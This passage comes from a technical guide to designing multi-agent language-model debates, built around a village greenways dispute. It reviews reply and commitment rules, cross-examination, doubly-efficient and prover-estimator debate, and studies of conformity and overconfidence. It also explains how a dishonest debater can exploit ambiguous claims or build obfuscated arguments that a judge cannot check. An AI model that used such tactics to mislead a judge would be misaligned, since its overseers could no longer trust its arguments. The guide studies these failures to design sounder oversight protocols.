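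A designer who wants good answers should also compare the debate with simply choosing from several drafts. Kaushal and Singh (2026) did this in *DeliberationBench* with 270 questions and five small models. Each model wrote a draft. In the staged debate, a separate agent defended each draft through an opening statement, rebuttals and a closing argument before GPT-4o picked the winner. In the baseline, GPT-4o read the five drafts and picked one immediately. In two other methods, a smaller model ranked or scored the drafts.

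GPT-4o then compared the chosen answers. The baseline won 82.5 percent of the time and the staged debate 13.8 percent. The debate used 15,884 tokens per question, about two and a half times the baseline's 6,400. The debate did little better on the questions where the drafts disagreed most, winning 15.1 percent of them to the baseline's 71.3 percent.

These numbers overstate the case against rebuttals. GPT-4o chose the baseline's answer and then graded it, so the grading partly measured whether GPT-4o still agreed with itself. When a debate led it to choose a different draft, it would tend to favour its original choice in the later comparison, which it made without seeing the debate. Claude 3.5 Haiku, used as a second grader, agreed with GPT-4o in only 68.4 percent of cases. The questions had reference answers, so counting how often each method chose a correct draft would have been a better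 test.

The win rates of the four methods also add up to about 100 percent, so they look like each method's share of all wins, although Kaushal and Singh describe pairwise comparisons with the baseline. If they are shares, 13.8 percent is not the rate at which debate beat the baseline head to head. The higher cost is still clear, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the rebuttals justified it.

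### A reply rule for the greenways debate

The greenways discussion is meant to show how the interests conflict, so its agents need to answer one another even if this wouldn't improve their score on an exam. Bo and colleagues' structured template had agents sort the whole discussion, and on this question rebuttal was 0.23 with it and 0.40 without any template. The rule below asks for less. It adapts the claim-ground-stance format and works alongside the evidence rule from the previous section:

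> Choose one numbered claim by another agent, preferably an unanswered one that conflicts with your position. Copy the claim and its number. Write AGREE, DISAGREE, EXTEND or QUESTION, and give your reason in one sentence. To disagree, quote a passage that counts against the claim, or explain why its cited passage does not support it. If you can do neither, write QUESTION and say what evidence you would need. Then make one numbered claim of your own, with its source.

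In the two invented messages below, the conservationist agent answers the farmer agent's earlier claim about dogs (F2), and the farmer agent replies.

| Part of the message | Conservationist agent | Farmer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claim it answers | F2: "A path across the fields would bring dogs in among the sheep." | C3: "A fence along the route would keep dogs away from the sheep." |
| Stance | DISAGREE. A fence would separate the path from the flock. | DISAGREE. The report found fewer attacks, not an end to them. |
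| Quotation | "Fencing the route halved dog attacks on sheep." | "Fencing the route halved dog attacks on sheep." |
| New claim | C3: "A fence along the route would keep dogs away from the sheep." | F4: "Even with a fence, dogs would still attack some sheep." |

Both agents quote the same sentence, and the second agent shows that the first claimed more than the sentence supports. In the next round, the community representative might extend F4 by proposing to close the path during lambing. The two messages disagree but share most of their vocabulary, so embedding similarity would be a poor target for this kind of exchange.

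Software should check that the claim number exists and that the copied wording matches. This prevents agents from answering claims that nobody made. In Wang and Yang's worked example, one agent disagrees with another over insulin, but the second agent's message in that round recommends metformin. The exchange doesn't show whether the second agent ever recommended insulin.

A judge model can then read each claim with its reply and decide whether the reply addresses the claim, which takes thirty calls for a full discussion. The designer should also have the judge compare the same replies with random claims from the discussion, to see how often agents contradict one another by accident. Finally, the designer can count the objections that the agent responsible for the claim never answered, and add them to that agent's prompt for the next round.

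## Holding agents to what they have said

An agent can answer every objection and still escape criticism by changing its claims during the debate. Suppose the farmer agent claims that a path across the fields would bring dogs among the sheep. When the conservationist agent points to a fenced path where dog attacks became less common, the farmer agent replies that it only meant unfenced paths. Two rounds later, it rejects a fenced greenway because of the dogs. Each message makes sense alone, so a reader has to compare them to notice the contradiction.

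Under a non-repudiation rule, the software records each agent's claims, and no agent may deny or silently drop a recorded claim. An agent that wants to retract a claim must say so in a set form. Without a way to retract, it would have to keep defending its mistakes.

Non-repudiation has a different meaning in computer security, where a sender who digitally signs a message cannot later deny having sent it. Signed logs are useful when different organisations run the agents and don't trust one another's transcripts. But signatures would prove that the farmer agent sent all its messages about dogs, not that the messages are consistent with one another.

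### Keeping a record of claims

The idea of keeping a record of what each agent has said comes from argumentation theory. In *Fallacies* (1970), the philosopher Charles Hamblin studied dialogues that follow explicit rules. *Wittgenstein's Influence On Hamblin's Concept Of 'Dialectical'* (2010) quotes him describing a system of such dialogues as "no more nor less than a regulated dialogue or family of dialogues". Each participant has a commitment store, a public list of statements that changes as the dialogue goes on.

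Walton, another philosopher of argument, asks whether a commitment is a state of mind or something we infer from what a person says and does. Hamblin took the second view, which suits language models because a designer can record what an agent has written without determining what it believes.

One of Hamblin's systems let both participants retract commitments endlessly, which makes arguing difficult for an opponent who has built a case on them. Walton and Krabbe addressed this problem in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) with a framework that holds arguers to their commitments in some cases and lets them retract in others.

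The software in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* follows a later system for persuasion dialogues, which Henry Prakken published in 2006. It has six moves.

| Move | What the speaker does | Effect on the speaker's record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Asserts a statement | Adds the statement |
| Since | Gives reasons for a challenged statement | Adds the reasons |
| Concede | Accepts the opponent's statement | Adds the statement |
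| Retract | Withdraws an earlier statement | Removes the statement |
| Why | Asks for reasons | None |
| Question | Asks for the other side's view | None |

An agent's claims and concessions both go on the record, but only claims can be challenged with "why", so an agent doesn't have to defend a point it concedes.

The next table continues the exchange about fencing from the previous section and shows the record after each of four turns.

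| Turn | Message | Farmer agent's record | Conservationist agent's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Farmer: CLAIM F2, "A path across the fields would bring dogs in among the sheep." | F2 | Empty |
| 2 | Conservationist: CLAIM C3, "A fence along the route would keep dogs away from the sheep." | F2 | C3 |
| 3 | Farmer: CLAIM F4, "Even with a fence, dogs would still attack some sheep." | F2, F4 | C3 |
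| 4 | Conservationist: CONCEDE F4. RETRACT C3, because the report found fewer attacks, not none. CLAIM C5, "A fence would roughly halve dog attacks." | F2, F4 | F4, C5 |

The agents now disagree about whether half the attacks would be acceptable, which is a narrower question than the one they started with. If the conservationist agent later writes that a fence would end the attacks, the software can point to F4. The following instruction would produce such a record:

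> Your numbered claims are listed below. Do not contradict them or change their meaning. To give one up, write RETRACT, its number and your reason. To narrow a claim, retract it and make a new one. To accept another agent's claim, write CONCEDE and its number.

When an agent retracts a claim, the claim and the reason for retracting it should stay visible, so that other agents can see which of their arguments relied on it. After each message, a judge model can compare the new claims with the same agent's earlier ones and report any contradiction. Before the last round, the software should list the claims that each agent has stopped mentioning and ask whether it still holds them. Designers can ignore the fall in non-repetition that results when agents restate these claims.

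The record should distinguish claims that nobody answered from claims that the agents agreed on. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (2025) counts statements as agreed if nobody has challenged them when the dialogue ends. Some competitive debate rules similarly treat an argument as conceded if the other side doesn't answer it. But language models often overlook claims, so "unanswered" is a more accurate label than "agreed".

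Implied claims are harder to record. *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) treats speakers as committed to both the literal meaning of their statements and what they imply in context. But a judge model that recorded implications might include claims the speaker never made. It's safer to have another agent ask the speaker about the implication, then record the answer.

### Commitment records with language models

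No experiment seems to have run the same debates with and without a commitment record, so nobody knows how much a record improves consistency. The closest test is *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, in which all 192 debates used a record. Thirteen students and three models (GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium, each in three versions) argued about government intervention in healthcare, immigration and welfare. A debater lost by conceding the opponent's opening claim or retracting its own.

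Online workers also read excerpts and chose the more persuasive debater. The nine model versions took the top nine places in that ranking. In the researchers' ranking by wins, a student came first and five of the top ten were students (five in the paper's table, but six in its text). The researchers conclude that the models were better at sounding persuasive than at arguing logically.

The ranking by wins is weak evidence for that. Each model decided for itself whether it had conceded or retracted, so a model could lose for admitting what a more stubborn model would deny. Some versions also included an instruction ranking concessions and retractions as the least persuasive moves. The researchers acknowledge that models may differ in their willingness to concede, and they report no margins of error for the rankings. A designer who wants honest retractions shouldn't count a retraction as a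 loss.

The record can also be wrong. In that system, a model labels each sentence with one of the six moves. On a test set of 60 sentences, the three models had average F1 scores of only about 0.60 to 0.62. Many of the errors came from confusing "why" with "question", which doesn't affect the record because neither move changes it. But GPT-4o, the best of the three, still scored only about 0.74 to 0.76 without those two moves. It would be better to have agents label their own moves, as in the instruction above, and to use a model only to check the labels.

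A designer could easily test the record's effect directly by running each greenways discussion with and without it. A separate judge model would then count contradictions, dropped claims and open retractions in both sets of transcripts. The judge should not see the record, since it would reveal which rule the agents had followed.

### Questioning a copy of the debater

An agent can reinterpret its earlier statements even when they are on record. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano report seeing this in debates they ran between people about physics problems. A dishonest debater would make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning suited the part of the argument under attack.

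There are four primes up to 10 (2, 3, 5 and 7), but in an example from the same project, a dishonest debater claims there are five, with three "between 0 and 5" and two "between 5 and 10". The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the opponent attacks the first count, and 5 and 7 if the opponent attacks the second. Either count is defensible alone, but the total includes 5 twice.

Barnes and Christiano's remedy was cross-examination. The software saves a copy of the debater whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant and quote the answer to the judge. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the opponent attacked, so it can't tailor its answer to the attack. If the copy's answer excludes 5 from "between 5 and 10", the second count is wrong. If its answer includes 5 in both ranges, the two counts overlap and can't be added.

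People can't be copied, so the researchers used workarounds, such as bringing in a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. For language models, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) suggests simply querying the same model with earlier debate messages removed from its prompt. In the greenways debate, the software would cut off the transcript just after claim F2 and ask the farmer agent, "Does F2 apply to a fenced path?" If the answer is yes, the report on fencing counts against F2. If the answer is no, F2 is no reason to reject a fenced greenway.

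The copy has no memory of a private meaning, so its answer shows only how the model interprets the claim without the attack in its context. That interpretation may vary between runs, so the software should ask several times and record the most common answer. If the answers are split, the agent should retract the claim and state it more precisely. The question also needs neutral wording, since some models tend to give whatever answer the question suggests.

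### Flaws that neither side can find

A commitment record and cross-examination both catch an agent that changes its story, but neither helps against a false argument that stays consistent and is too large for anyone to find the error in it. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so it must have factors, but nobody knows a practical way to find them. The honest debater presents the test and a proof that it works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Dividing the range again only produces more claims of the same kind.

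The method also works outside number theory. Suppose a debater has to defend a false conclusion, F. The debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true, then argues both that A is true and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but nobody can tell which without knowing whether A is true. The debater can then split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds, there are 1,024 claims and only one is false. A judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1 percent chance of finding the false one.

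The judge also can't reject every long argument in which the opponent claims a flaw but can't locate it, because a dishonest opponent can make the same claim about an honest argument that is long and depends on every step. In both cases, nearly every step the judge checks will be correct. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might see through the RSA example, because finding factors is much harder than running the test. But they thought that, for all the physics questions they were studying, they could build obfuscated arguments that were hard to tell from honest ones. They did not measure how often such arguments fooled judges.

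### Doubly-efficient debate

One solution is to require the whole argument in writing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues analyse debates about tasks that a person could check step by step, given enough time. Their simplest protocol with cross-examination works like this:

1. Debater A does the task and writes out every step.
2. Debater B names one step that it says is wrong, and the earlier lines on which that step depends.
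3. The judge reads only those lines and checks the step. A wins if the step is correct, and B wins if it isn't.

If A's work is correct, B has no error to find. If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by redoing the task. "Doubly efficient" means the honest debater needs little more computation than the task requires, and the judge needs far less. The result holds even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power.

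The protocol avoids the RSA problem by excluding the dishonest argument. If A tried to prove that a 617-digit number has no factors by checking every possibility, it would have to write more steps than any computer could store. But the protocol also excludes true conclusions that A can't justify in full, such as an expert's judgement based on long experience.

People don't always agree about whether a step is correct, so another version uses probabilities. Suppose A is reviewing research on caffeine and learning, and leaves out a study because of a flaw in its method. A must estimate what fraction of people would agree that the flaw exists, say three quarters. If B disputes the estimate, the judge asks a sample of people, and A wins if the result is close enough to the estimate.

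The number of human judgements needed depends on how much small errors in individual judgements can change the final answer. It does not depend on the length of the task, but it may still be far too large to be practical. With the paper's constants, the disputed step would need about 20 million human judgements for a task in which the error in the final answer is no larger than the largest error in any one judgement. The researchers probably chose these constants to make the proof simple, and their computer-checked version uses different ones.

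### Prover-estimator debate

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the need to write everything out. One debater, the prover, answers a question and defends the answer, while the other, the estimator, estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover gives a yes-or-no answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
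2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the question into a few smaller claims.
3. The estimator then gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another. The prover gains if these new estimates show an error in the direction it named, and loses if they show the opposite.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the debaters repeat steps 2 and 3 for that claim.
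5. In the last round, a human judgement replaces the new estimates.

The estimator only needs to give reasonable odds, whereas in most earlier protocols the opponent had to find the flaw. In the RSA example, the estimator can say that one of the two claims must be false and give each an even chance of being the false one. The prover could gain from this only if it knew which half of the range contains a factor, which it doesn't. The prover also gains at the start only to the extent that its answer agrees with the estimator's opening probability, which would be low for a false answer.

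The protocol can reject true conclusions if the arguments for them are fragile. To guarantee that an honest prover wins, the researchers require stability:

chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × largest chance that any one claim is wrong

A lower ρ (rho) means a sturdier argument. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, errors would have to overturn a quarter of those favorable studies before the majority disappeared, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument that fails if any one of ten claims is false has a ρ of 10, because a 1 percent chance of error in each claim could add up to a 10 percent chance that the argument fails.

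The number of debates needed to get a useful training signal is roughly ρ raised to the power of the number of rounds, so the difference grows with each round. Three rounds require about 64 debates for the drug argument and 1,000 for the ten-claim argument. The second figure is no better than picking claims at random.

An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which invalidated its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the definition and the proof. The guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol can fail on a particular one. The honest prover must also know the answer to every smaller claim it raises. In the paper's bound, going from five claims per round to ten multiplies the estimator's computation by about 65,000. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead studies efficient protocols with one prover and no opponent.

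### From theorems to prompted models

These theorems describe what debaters would gain from honesty under particular rules and rewards. If training brings the debaters close to their best strategies, the prover should usually answer correctly. A prompt doesn't give a model these rewards or teach it to play well. An agent told to act as an estimator may give poor odds, and one told to find the wrong step may miss it.

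Even for trained models, the proof doesn't provide a training method. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a good estimator exists by describing a procedure that would construct it, but the procedure needs the true answers, which the debate is supposed to find. Their result means that a suitable estimator needn't be impossibly large, though it's still unknown whether ordinary training would find one.

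Both papers also treat human judgement as the standard of correctness. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* instead allows for mistakes by the person checking, and shows that extra checks can make a true claim more likely to be rejected. Suppose a reviewer carries out each check correctly 95 percent of the time and rejects a claim after one failed check. If the mistakes are independent and always make a true claim fail, a true claim has a 36 percent chance of passing twenty checks.

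The theorems don't cover the greenways question because people can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to build the path. They could apply only to factual parts of the discussion, such as whether a cost estimate adds up. Still, they suggest some useful rules for prompted agents. An agent that presents a long calculation should number its steps, and an opponent should name the step it disputes. If the opponent can't find an error, it should be allowed to say how likely it thinks one is and why.

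Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest having two models go through an argument step by step and assign a probability that each claim is true, then comparing the results. A designer could look first at the claims where the probabilities differ widely.

The software can also use the commitment record to test an argument's stability. Before the last round, it can remove an agent's supporting claims one at a time and check whether the conclusion still follows. If the farmer agent's case depends entirely on F2, the claim about the dogs, the other agents should focus their remaining messages on that claim.

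## Deciding when an agent may change its position

An agent can change its position without withdrawing any of its recorded claims. For example, the farmer agent might still claim that a path would bring dogs among the sheep, but accept a greenway because the village has no other safe route. A designer has to decide whether to allow such changes, and on what grounds.

Fixed positions suit judged debate, but they make an agent defend its assigned answer even after its opponent has refuted it. Free revision lets a group correct its mistakes, but its members may conform to a wrong majority. Under reasoned revision, an agent may change its position only if it gives a reason, as in Wang and Yang's Grounded Debate Protocol. Readers can check the reason afterwards, but the rule protects the discussion only if agents can tell good reasons from bad ones.

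Some prompts mix these policies. One in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend but also tells it to "adopt valid points" and "converge to the best-supported conclusion". These instructions conflict whenever the best-supported conclusion is the opponent's.

### Why free revision may add nothing

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, argue that discussion leaves the agents' expected accuracy unchanged, and that the gains credited to group debate come from the vote at the end. In their model, an agent keeps a count for each possible answer. Its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total, and it gives the answer with that probability. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's count for every agent, including itself, that gave that answer.

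Suppose three copies of a model discuss whether fencing reduced dog attacks, and the right answer is yes. Each copy starts with a count of 3 for yes and 2 for no, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. The table shows what can happen in one round.

| Agents that answer yes | Probability | New counts (yes, no) | New belief in yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3, 5 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 4, 4 | 0.500 |
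| 2 | 0.432 | 5, 3 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6, 2 | 0.750 |

If we weight each new belief by its probability, the average is 0.6, exactly where the agents started. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale:

expected belief after the next round = belief now

Some discussions may go well and others badly, but the gains and losses cancel out, whereas voting does help. Before discussion, the majority of three such agents is right 64.8 percent of the time, and the majority of five 68.3 percent. If the three agents vote after one round of discussion, the figure falls slightly to 64.2 percent, because agents that have read the same answers tend to make the same mistakes.

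The proof requires that an agent's belief equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition. The model also assumes that agents only count answers, so a careful argument counts no more than a guess, and that they never find a mistake by rereading a source. These assumptions leave out most of what a debate is supposed to add. The proof therefore shows that agents gain nothing on average if all they do is count one another's answers, but it doesn't show that debate is useless.

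Choi and colleagues had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks, with and without discussion. With Qwen2.5-7B, a vote without discussion averaged 76.9 percent accuracy, compared with 73.8 percent for the best debate format. With Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 72.4 and 69.9 percent.

Qwen's whole shortfall comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99 percent with voting and 76 percent with that debate format. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73 percent. Longer arithmetic debates scored only 67 percent, below the 81 percent of a single agent, so discussion seems to have done harm there. By contrast, Du and colleagues had found that three agents did much better on sums after discussion than with a vote alone. The effect evidently depends on the model and the prompt, so a designer can't assume that discussion will help, or even that it will do no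 harm.

### When discussion can beat a vote

Most replies to Choi and colleagues accept the proof and change an assumption. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had agents report their confidence from 0 to 10 and give more weight to confident answers. If confident answers are right more often, belief in the right answer rises on average. In the fencing example, if every right answer counted double, the average belief after one round would be 0.66.

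The second change was to generate ten starting answers and keep the five that differed most from one another. This raised the share of questions with at least one right starting answer from 79 to 91 percent for Qwen and from 74 to 90 percent for Llama. Together, the two changes beat majority voting in all eight comparisons for each model, by 0.2 to 7.1 points.

This doesn't show that prompting models to state their confidence would work. Zhu and colleagues trained the models to report confidence accurately and to use other agents' confidence, but apparently compared them with a vote among models without this training. Without such training, models are often very confident in wrong answers. Variety may also matter less than the main result suggests, since in ordinary debates its correlation with the gain from discussion was only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.02 for Llama.

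*Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) changes a different assumption and lets each agent add its own private critique to its counts. If training makes the critiques favour the truth, the agents' beliefs drift towards the right answer. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) cites a theorem by Hu and colleagues in which accuracy rises if at least one agent's answer strongly fits the truth. In the experiments in *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate helped more when the starting answers more often included a right one that the vote had missed.

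One right answer in the group may not be enough, though. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o agents four answers from other agents and varied how many were right. The agents' accuracy was 5.6 percent when none of the four was right, 14.0 percent with one, 61.2 percent with two and 89.2 percent with three. They rarely picked out a lone right answer, much as the counting model predicts.

The greenways agents fit that model less well because they run on different LLMs and have different documents. The conservationist agent may have information about fencing that the farmer agent could not have inferred. Discussion can therefore help, provided the agents share such information and not just their answers.

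### How speaking order moves agents

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* tested how agents influence one another when there is no agreed right answer. Sachdeva and van Nuenen took 1,000 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame. Agents chose among five verdicts and debated until they agreed or had completed four rounds. They wrote either simultaneously or in turn (round-robin).

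When agents wrote simultaneously, GPT-4.1 rarely changed its first verdict. It did so in 3.1 percent of disputes against Claude and 0.6 percent against Gemini, while Claude changed its verdict in 28.2 percent of its debates with GPT-4.1 and Gemini in 41.2 percent. In round-robin debates, GPT-4.1 seemed more compliant. Nearly 90 percent of debates ended in agreement in the first round when Claude spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, compared with only about 40 percent when the order was reversed. When the two wrote their first verdicts independently, they agreed in 66 percent of disputes.

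The researchers fitted a statistical model to separate an agent's tendency to keep its own last verdict from the influence of verdicts it had just read. The table shows how much each factor multiplied the odds of choosing a verdict, with 1 meaning no effect.

| Agent | Its own verdict in the previous round | Each matching verdict earlier in the current round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
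| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 | 5.2 |

GPT-4.1 therefore tended to keep its verdict if it had already given one, and to follow the other agent if it had not. A designer can prevent much of this by collecting every agent's first answer before any agent reads another's.

Prompts had less influence than speaking order. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* told agents to change their verdicts if necessary, but not just to reach consensus. Deleting the part of the prompt that set the agents' goals didn't affect how often they changed their verdicts. Telling them to give consensus as much weight as correctness led to more changes but no more agreement. Telling them to focus on convincing their opponent reduced both changes and agreement. Each debate ran only once and the models are old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to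 current models.

Speaking order can also affect accuracy. *When Order Matters* tested debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, using ten pairings and 798 multiple-choice questions. The stronger agent spoke first in some debates and last in others. On questions where the two sides disagreed before the debate and the group later chose one side's answer, the group chose the stronger agent's answer 79.8 percent of the time when that agent spoke first and 58.8 percent when it spoke last. Group accuracy was 68.8 percent when the stronger agent spoke first and 66.4 percent when it spoke last.

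Telling the stronger agent to be less agreeable recovered part of the loss. When the stronger agent spoke last, this instruction raised its influence by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6 points. Also making the weaker agents more agreeable increased the stronger agent's influence further, but accuracy fell back by about 0.9 points, apparently because deference suppressed useful contributions from the weaker agents.

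Both orders were more accurate than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3 percent. A simple vote would have done badly because the two copies of the weaker model would usually have outvoted the stronger one. However, the stronger model answered only once when alone, while each debating agent answered four times, so some of the gain may come from reconsidering rather than from discussion.

For greenways, nobody can say which agent is the strongest, and putting one first would give the interest it represents an advantage. Rotating the order spreads this advantage over the discussion, but the agent that goes first still has it in the first round. This is another reason to collect the first answers separately.

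### Confidence that rises without a new argument

An agent's confidence may also change independently of what the others think. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, studied this by running each of three models three times on each of ten medical cases, for a total of 90 runs. In each run, three copies of a model gave probabilities for possible diseases, then revised them over five rounds. Each agent saw its own previous answer and one neighbour's.

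With Llama-3.1-70B, an agent's probability for the right disease rose more than 0.10 above the group's highest starting value in 77 percent of runs. The same happened in 27 percent of runs with gpt-oss-20b and 23 percent with Qwen3-32B. In one Llama run, the probability went from 0.60 to 0.93. Averaging alone could not produce these rises, because it keeps every probability within the group's starting range.

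Pokharel and Dantu suggest that each agent has a hidden anchor, a belief that pulls on it regardless of what its neighbour writes:

next belief = belief + α × (neighbour's belief − belief) + β × (anchor − belief)

Here α is the strength of the neighbour's pull on the agent, and β is the strength of the anchor's. Suppose an agent and its neighbour both give a probability of 0.60, and the agent's anchor is 0.95. With β at 0.34, about the average in the experiment, the anchor alone moves the agent to 0.72.

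Only Llama's results support this explanation well. When the researchers fitted the equation to two runs and used it to predict a third, it explained 44 percent of the variation in Llama's changes, compared with about 5 percent for simpler rules. It was no better than those rules for Qwen and much worse for gpt-oss. The anchor is also inferred from the agents' answers, and no one has found it inside the model. Other explanations are possible, such as agents becoming more definite each time they restate a view.

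Rising confidence isn't evidence that a discussion is working. Llama's probabilities changed the most, but its groups settled on the right disease in only 43 percent of runs, compared with 57 percent for the other two models. If all three greenways agents grow more certain, a designer should still ask which new claim justified the increase.

### What fixed positions do to confidence

Fixing agents' positions prevents conformity, but it doesn't make them better at judging their own case. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates among ten models on six policy motions. Debaters had to support each opening claim with evidence or a principle, quote the opponent's exact claim before rebutting it, and weigh the main disagreements at the end. The judging criteria also covered arguments that a debater had failed to answer.

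After each speech, the debater privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should add up to about 100 percent. Instead, debaters gave themselves an average chance of 72.9 percent after their opening speeches, 77.7 percent after the rebuttals and 83.3 percent at the end. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides' final estimates of their own chances were at least 75 percent.

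Differences in ability can't explain the rise in confidence, because confidence also rose when a model debated a copy of itself, from 64.1 to 75.2 percent. When models were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50 percent, their confidence started there but still rose to 57.1 percent. Asking debaters to consider why their opponent might win limited the rise more, to 3.1 points (from 67.0 to 70.1 percent).

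Prasad and Nguyen didn't run the same debates under looser rules, so the strict rules may not have caused the overconfidence. They show that quoting and answering an opponent's claims isn't enough to make an agent more doubtful. The debaters were estimating their chance of winning, not the chance that their side was right, so a designer should not use these estimates to decide which side has the better case or when a debate can stop.

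### When a bad reason works as well as a good one

Requiring agents to give reasons when they change position seems to avoid both conformity and stubbornness, but it can't by itself stop a model from accepting a bad reason. Hao and colleagues tested for this problem by telling an agent that it had previously given the right answer, then showing it another agent's wrong answer with varying amounts of support. The table shows how often agents adopted the wrong answer.

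| What came with the wrong answer | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General text that did not solve the question | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

The 500 cases were chosen because GPT-4o seemed likely to make such mistakes on them, so the rates would be lower in an ordinary debate. The comparison between rows is more useful. All three models were most likely to give in to a plausible wrong argument. GPT-4o also gave in more often to text that only looked like reasoning, while DeepSeek did so less often. The texts differed in length, which may explain part of the effect.

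Telling agents to be more independent doesn't solve the problem either. In the ordinary debates, the clearest cases of conformity included 295 switches from a right answer to a wrong one and 349 from a wrong answer to a right one. The researchers told the agents most likely to switch (the top fifth) to think independently. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1 points, with no detectable gain in accuracy. The same kind of instruction raised accuracy by 14.6 points in a high-risk group, but the researchers had used the right answers to select that group, and designers rarely have those answers.

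The wording of the request also affects how often agents change their answers. When agents were shown their earlier answer and asked to answer again, they changed 8.8 percent of answers. When they were explicitly asked to reconsider, they changed 16.7 percent. A prompt that invites agents to reconsider every round will therefore produce some changes unrelated to the discussion.

### Disagreement Resolution

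Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, built a full protocol around reasoned revision. It brings together two strong agents that have given different answers, and a weaker model that acts as judge. In each turn, the agents go through these steps:

1. Each agent reads the other's last argument and identifies the crux, the specific premise or step on which they disagree.
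2. It updates its confidence in the two answers.
3. It either retains its own answer or adopts the other agent's, and writes a new argument.
4. The discussion ends if the agents now agree. Otherwise it continues for up to five turns.

The judge then reads the transcript and gives a final answer. In the comparison debates, the agents had to defend their starting answers throughout.

The researchers used difficult multiple-choice questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, and kept only those that exactly one of the two agents answered correctly. They tested two pairs of agents (GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking) and two judges (GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B). The table shows average accuracy over the four combinations of agent pair and judge. In the column for separate arguments, the judge read arguments that each agent wrote without seeing the other's.

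| Benchmark | Stronger agent alone | Separate arguments | Debate | Disagreement Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 63% | 56% | 57% | 71% |
| SuperGPQA | 69% | 59% | 52% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 62% | 55% | 38% | 49% |
| All three | 65% | 57% | 49% | 62% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of benchmark, agents and judge. But debate was a weak baseline, since choosing between the two answers at random would have been right half the time. Always taking the stronger agent's answer would have been slightly more accurate than Disagreement Resolution overall. The same agent in each pair was stronger on all three benchmarks, so a designer could have identified it with a few test questions.

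The results also depend heavily on which models are paired. With GLM and Kimi, Disagreement Resolution scored 67.6 percent and debate scored 46.3 percent. With GPT-4o and Claude, Disagreement Resolution scored 56.5 percent and debate scored 52.2 percent, while separate arguments scored higher than both at 59.3 percent.

GPT-4o adopted the other agent's answer in 86 percent of its decisions, giving up a right answer in 36 percent of all decisions and a wrong one in 50 percent. This looks more like a habit of agreeing than a careful response to reasons. Kimi switched in only 35 percent of its decisions.

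The judge did little to correct such mistakes. The agents reached agreement in at least 96 percent of cases, and the judge accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. Jiang and colleagues call agreement on a wrong answer an "agreement trap", and the protocol does not guard against it. With stronger judges, debate outperformed Disagreement Resolution by about 3 or 4 points, probably because these judges could follow the arguments themselves. The researchers also assume that the agents follow their instructions honestly, so the protocol does not protect against a hostile participant.

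Disagreement Resolution is therefore a reasonable choice when the judge is weak and the agents are known to keep their positions under pressure. The crux is useful even without the rest of the protocol because it shows a reader which step to check. A designer could have the judge check that step against a source before accepting any agreement.

### A revision rule for the greenways debate

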